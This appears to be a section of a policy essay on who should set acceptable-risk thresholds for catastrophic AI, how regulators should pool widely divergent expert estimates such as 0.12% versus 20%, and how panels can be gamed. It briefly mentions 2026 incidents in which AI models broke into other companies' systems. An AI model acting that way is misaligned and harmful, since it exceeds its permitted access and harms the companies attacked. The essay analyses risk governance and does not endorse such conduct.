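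Support for panels is harder to interpret, because it's easy to agree that everyone should be involved. The survey had no question about how a panel should decide when a company and the people exposed to its risks disagree. Respondents wanted input from academics (1.43) and companies (1.12) more than from the public (0.66). That makes sense for estimating a risk, but it is odd for deciding how much risk to accept, because the public has as good a claim to make that decision as any academic. Some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute.

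The experts gave mild support to three ways of choosing a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and comparing costs with benefits (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). This is slightly inconsistent with their support for other industries' limits, because the US nuclear safety goals are based on everyday risks. They also agreed more strongly that other industries' limits may not apply to AI (0.82) than that AI's limits should be based on them.

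Their preferred structure resembled Britain's. They wanted one level above which risks are unacceptable (average rating 1.25) and another below which companies need do nothing more (0.91). Between the two, they thought companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They also wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They thought a company should examine a model further before releasing it if the model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). The average rating for a strict rule, such as a ban on release, was zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of risk estimates, though a split between supporters and opponents can also produce an average of zero.

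People in the private sector were less keen on outside involvement. For example, they gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

The survey can't show whether experts want thresholds at all, because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask. They acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Only 116 people completed the survey. It took place well before the incidents of 2026 in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, so opinions may have changed.

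### Who chooses the level now

Current rules mostly leave the level of risk to the AI companies, the option the respondents liked least. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Harm it covers | Highest permitted probability | Who chooses the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, since May 2024 | "Severe risks" | None given | Each company |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law, since July 2025 | Large-scale "systemic" risks | None given | Each company, subject to EU review |
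| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None given | Each company |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same as California's | None given | Each company |
| White House accord | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Includes hacking, biological and chemical threats | None given | Each company |

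At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have since given little justification for them. They cite a METR review of 12 published company policies, which found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release and eight had conditions for halting its development. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale", but doesn't define "severe" with a number.

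The EU's rules involve more outside scrutiny. The AI Act identifies models that may pose systemic risks partly by whether their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice asks the developer of such a model to define levels of risk, mainly by what the model can do. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, allow a margin of safety, and hold back the model if the risk is too high. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining companies in August 2026 for breaking the underlying law. EU officials can therefore challenge a company's reasoning, but they have no common figure for acceptable risk to compare it with.

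California and New York define the harm much more precisely than its probability. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale in the table, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The harm must come from certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The British advice on large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it specifies a yearly chance of one in 5,000. One company could take "material" to mean a chance of one in 100, and another could take it to mean one in a million. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states require large developers to publish their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

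New York nearly gave the state more say over how much risk is acceptable. PYMNTS describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of doing $1 billion in damage. The attorney general and the courts would eventually have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, since the word sets no numerical limit. After technology companies objected, the governor agreed to sign the bill only if legislators changed it, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The final version follows California's approach. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so a developer now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and up to $3 million after that, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

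New York is preparing to enforce the law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration for large developers opened on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a special enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new state office can make rules under the Act, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends, which could include a clearer definition of "material". Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

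The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a poll reported in the same article, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

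The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

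A standard for controls is also different from a limit on risk. An auditor can check whether a company's monitoring detects attempted hacking as often as the company intended, but this check doesn't determine how much danger is acceptable when the monitoring fails. Unless the companies agree on a common level of acceptable risk, two of them could pass their audits in 2027 while accepting risks that differ a hundredfold.

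## Applying a limit when the estimates straddle it

Even if governments gave every company the same limit, regulators would have to compare it with estimates on both sides of it. At the end of the 2023 project on AI risk, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. Suppose the limit is 5%, which is extremely lax by the standards of aviation or nuclear power but makes the difficulty easy to see. A regulator would probably start by combining the two estimates into one, and the result depends heavily on the method.

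### Two averages on opposite sides of the limit

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{0.0012+0.20}{2}\approx 0.10$$

For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0012}{0.9988}\times\frac{0.20}{0.80}}\approx 0.0173$$

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of about 1.7%. The arithmetic mean is twice the limit, and the geometric mean is about a third of it. The choice of method matters less when experts are closer together. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%, for whom the two means are 5.5% and 3.2%.

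The best argument for the arithmetic mean applies when one of the groups is right and the regulator has no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which makes about 10% overall. US nuclear regulators rely on the same reasoning when they design for the mean earthquake hazard. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) adds that if a group combines its estimates in any other way, there is another figure that every member expects to be more accurate.

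But the arithmetic mean hardly responds to differences between very low estimates. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this sensitivity as an advantage of the geometric mean, and reports that the method typically beats simple averaging on real forecasts. The main evidence comes from geopolitical questions that were soon settled, so it is a weak guide to combining estimates of extinction risk. The sensitivity can also be a fault, because a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

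The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both groups agree that some finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics' estimate rises to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%, so the arithmetic mean is 36%. A regulator who averaged first and then applied the finding to the 10% would get 53%. The geometric mean is 15% in either order.

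However, the geometric mean can change when organisers split a question into parts. Suppose the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.11% for misuse of AI and 0.01% for loss of control, while the concerned group's 20% consists of 1% and 19%. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the two groups' estimates for misuse, for loss of control and for no catastrophe, then rescales the three results to add up to 100%. The combined risk from misuse and loss of control is then 0.85%, compared with 1.7% when the question is not split. With a limit of 1%, splitting the question would change the decision. The arithmetic mean is 10% either way.

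*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both problems. It also cites statisticians who accept this, because a panel isn't a person and its combined estimate needn't behave like one person's beliefs. For a regulator, the splitting problem seems worse, because whoever writes the questions could exploit it. Dietrich and List point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that nobody can manipulate an arithmetic mean by adding events to the list or removing them.

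They defend arithmetic averaging as a fair way to represent everyone's opinions, but not as a way to work out what the evidence supports. For that, they prefer the geometric method when experts have the same information, and a method that multiplies probabilities when each has private information. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, see different and independent evidence, and each arrive at 5%. Any average of their answers is 5%, but their combined evidence supports about 21%.

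Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that the right method also depends on what the experts are estimating. Two people watch different tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30. If they predict the next toss, the arithmetic mean of their answers is close to 50%, which is what all 200 tosses suggest. But if each gives a probability distribution for the coin's bias, the arithmetic mean has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, even though the combined tosses suggest a fair coin. The geometric mean has a single peak at 50%, but with only as much certainty as 100 tosses would justify, rather than 200.

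The two sides of the AI project had shared their evidence for eight weeks, which favours the geometric method and its answer of 1.7%. But they still held rival views of how the world works, and if only one view can be right, that favours the arithmetic method and its answer of 10%. The theory therefore doesn't settle which figure to use. Both figures also hide the split, because a panel whose members all said 10% would have the same average as two groups at 0.12% and 20%.

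*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests keeping such judgments separate and checking how each affects the result. For a risk limit, that means asking whether the regulator's decision would depend on which group was right.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Limits in other industries usually apply to a year, so the estimates need converting. If a risk *p* is spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the yearly risk is

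$$h=-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{77}$$

This gives 0.000016 for the sceptics, or about one in 64,000, and 0.0029 for the concerned group, or about one in 345.

| Yearly limit | Sceptics' estimate | Concerned group's estimate | Does the regulator need to know who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 16 times the limit | 2,900 times the limit | No, both exceed it |
| 1 in 10,000 | About a sixth of the limit | 29 times the limit | Yes |
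| 1 in 100 | Far below the limit | Less than a third of the limit | No, neither exceeds it |

The dispute matters only for limits between one in 64,000 and one in 345. Britain's upper limit for risks to the public, one in 10,000, is in that range. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk is about the same as the risk of extinction. Under the British scheme, AI would be unacceptable on the concerned group's estimate and tolerable on the sceptics', though the sceptics' figure is still 16 times the level at which companies could stop looking for improvements. On either estimate, companies would have to add any safeguard whose cost wasn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

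Spreading the risk evenly is a big simplification. If the concerned group's 20% all fell within 20 years, the yearly risk in that period would be about 1.1%, which exceeds every limit in the table. Organisers could avoid this by asking for an estimate for each decade.

The sceptic went further, wanting the same policy for a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, or about 4.8 billion people. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm the policy would do. Suppose a long pause in AI development would remove a tenth of the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives. If the risk is 1%, the pause prevents 4.8 million expected deaths, fewer than the lives lost to the delay. If the risk is 25%, it prevents 120 million, and the pause is clearly worth it.

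A testing requirement that removed a hundredth of the risk but caused 10,000 deaths through delays would pass at either estimate, since it would prevent at least 480,000 expected deaths. So the sceptic was right about measures that do little harm, but not about those that do a great deal. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* claims only that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. It doesn't specify which precautions, and the difference between 1% and 25% starts to matter when choosing them.

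These sums count only people alive today. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept much more expensive measures at 1%, which brings the sceptic's claim closer to the truth. Whether to count those generations is a question of values, so better forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

### Deciding in the contested zone

When the limit does fall between the estimates, the regulator needs a rule for acting without knowing who is right. Here is what several rules imply for the two figures and a limit of 5%, with equal weight on each group where the rule needs weights:

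| Rule | What the regulator compares with the limit | Decision | Who bears the cost if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the arithmetic mean | 10% | Restrict | Developers and people who would have benefited |
| Act on the geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | Allow | Everyone exposed to the risk |
| Act on the 95th percentile | 20% | Restrict | Developers and people who would have benefited |
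| Restrict if any credible estimate exceeds the limit | 20% | Restrict | Developers and people who would have benefited |
| Restrict only if every credible estimate exceeds it | 0.12% | Allow | Everyone exposed to the risk |
| Minimise the largest regret | Nothing (the rule compares costs) | Depends on the cost of restricting | Depends on the decision |
| Make the developer prove safety | 20%, until new evidence lowers it | Restrict for now | Developers and people who would have benefited |

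If the regulator uses the arithmetic mean, it restricts AI when the concerned group's weight is above about 25%. If it uses the 95th percentile, a weight of 5% is enough. At a weight of 6%, the mean would be 1.3%, but the 95th percentile would be 20%. At a weight of 4%, the 95th percentile would be 0.12%. An upper percentile gives more protection in case a minority is right, but when opinion falls into two camps, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the decision.

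A regulator can avoid weighting the estimates by keeping the whole range, from 0.12% to 20%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, and *Opinion Pooling* treats it as an alternative to averaging. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* already lets experts give upper and lower bounds on a probability instead of a single number.

A range reflects the experts' disagreement, but the regulator still has to decide how to act on it. Planning for the highest estimate leads to a restriction, while waiting until every estimate exceeds the limit leads to permission. Either approach lets one person with an extreme view determine the result, so it matters a great deal who decides which estimates are credible. The proposal to require more confidence when the stakes are higher would make the range wider for AI catastrophe than for ordinary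 hazards, but someone would have to decide how wide.

Regret, in decision theory, is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in hindsight. Take the same pause, which removes a tenth of the risk and costs 10 million lives, and suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. These are the regrets, in expected lives:

| | If the sceptics are right (0.12%) | If the concerned group is right (20%) |
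|---|---|---|
| Pause | 9 million | 0 |
| Don't pause | 0 | 150 million |

The largest regret from pausing is 9 million lives and the largest from not pausing is 150 million, so the rule favours a pause. It would do so until the pause cost about 80 million lives. That is exactly the point at which a regulator using the arithmetic mean would change course as well. If *C* is the cost of acting and *b₁* and *b₂* are the benefits according to the lower and higher estimates, the regrets are *C* − *b₁* and *b₂* − *C*, and acting has the smaller regret when

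$$C<\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}$$

With two views and a simple choice between acting and not acting, minimising regret therefore means giving the views equal weight. With more than two, only the highest and lowest affect the result. The highest individual estimate in the 2023 project was 55% and the lowest was one in a million. With those figures instead, the regulator would accept a pause that caused up to 220 million deaths.

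Regulators can also decide who has to produce the evidence. Touzet and colleagues describe a process in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a preset threshold before certifying a system for use. If the developer also had to prove that the risk was below 5%, it would need evidence strong enough to bring a concerned expert's estimate down from 20%. That evidence would have to be about 4.8 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. If the regulator instead had to prove that the risk was above 5%, it would need evidence strong enough to raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12%. That evidence would have to be about 44 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is.

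Current tests don't come close to either. In the 2023 project, Yael, a concerned participant, would have lowered their estimate only from 22.9% to 19.4% if testers found no dangerous abilities by 2030, which implies a factor of about 1.2. A developer with the burden of proof might therefore face a restriction for many years. But it would have a strong reason to pay for better evidence, and it has the best access to its own models.

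*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the burden should be on the government. It says that no comparable past events or tested theory support these estimates, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which it says would impose large costs on some companies and users to prevent a speculative danger.

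This is a serious objection to expensive restrictions, but a similar one applies to permission. A company that releases a dangerous model exposes other people to harm based on its own disputed belief that the model is safe enough, and many of those people never agreed to this. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas the regulator can lift a restriction if the sceptics turn out to be right, though that won't help patients who died waiting for a treatment. The burden of proof should therefore probably stay with the government for smaller risks and shift towards the developer as the possible harm grows.

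### Shading estimates and packing panels

People have a reason to influence a panel's figure once it can stop a product. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) observes that any expert's view helps some stakeholders and hurts others. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time. Several controversies have arisen over committee members' conflicts of interest.

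How much an expert can gain by misreporting an estimate depends on how the panel's estimates are pooled. Suppose a panel has ten members and the limit is 1%. In one case, all ten believe the risk is 2%, but one member reports a risk of one in a billion to help a developer. In another, all ten believe the risk is 0.5%, but one member reports 50% to force a restriction.

| Method | One of ten understates (honest answer 2%) | One of ten overstates (honest answer 0.5%) |
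|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.8% | 5.45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.38% | 0.85% |
| Median | 2% | 0.5% |

A single expert who exaggerates the risk can push the arithmetic mean over the limit, and one who understates it can pull the geometric mean under it, but neither can move the median. A company would therefore have reason to lobby for the geometric mean, and a campaigner for the arithmetic mean.

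Laraki and Varloot study pooling methods with this kind of protection. They assume that each expert wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to their own belief. If the panel uses the median, an expert whose belief is above or below the panel's figure can't pull it closer by giving a more extreme answer. This holds for any threshold, even if nobody knows in advance which one the regulator will use. But the median doesn't protect against an expert who privately believes 5% and wants the panel's figure to be 0.1%. That expert can lower the median by answering below it, though usually only as far as the next expert's answer.

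Two methods can both resist shading and still give different results. The median of all 22 participants in the 2023 project was about 2.2%, halfway between the most worried sceptic's 2% and the least worried concerned participant's 2.4%. Laraki and Varloot also propose a method that represents minority views better. For a yes-or-no event and 22 experts, it works as if the organisers added 23 fixed answers, evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, and took the median of the whole set. For the same participants, that gives between 20% and 23%. A regulator with a 5% limit would therefore allow AI if it used the participants' median and restrict it if it used the second method.

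No pooling method protects against a biased choice of members. If the project had included 14 sceptics and eight concerned participants with the same spread of views, the median would have been between 0.12% and 2%. With eight sceptics and 14 concerned participants, it would have been between 2.4% and 20%. This bias can arise without anyone lying, or even without the person choosing the panel intending it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

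*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) notes that forecasters do best by telling the truth when organisers wait for the outcome and then pay them under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected payment for reporting one's real belief. This works for forecasts of next year's cyberattacks but not of extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait, but participants in a similar tournament could now score well by repeating the 2022 tournament's medians, which are public.

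Calibration questions don't solve the problem either. An expert could answer them honestly to earn a large weight, then distort the answer to the target question. Past accuracy would reveal very little about a habit of overstating rare risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a hypothetical forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. Organisers would need around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of showing that this person is worse than a fully honest forecaster.

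The essay also claims that forecasters who are unsure should report the top of their range, because one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong. This goes too far, because someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the bottom of the range, but it is an honest probability, not an exaggeration.

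The most useful safeguards are therefore ones that organisers put in place before anyone gives an estimate. They can publish the limit, the pooling method and exactly how they will divide the question, and require members to declare who pays them. Each side of a known dispute could nominate candidates, and a random draw could decide who serves. Afterwards, the organisers can recalculate the result with each member left out. If removing one person would reverse the decision, the regulator should know before acting.
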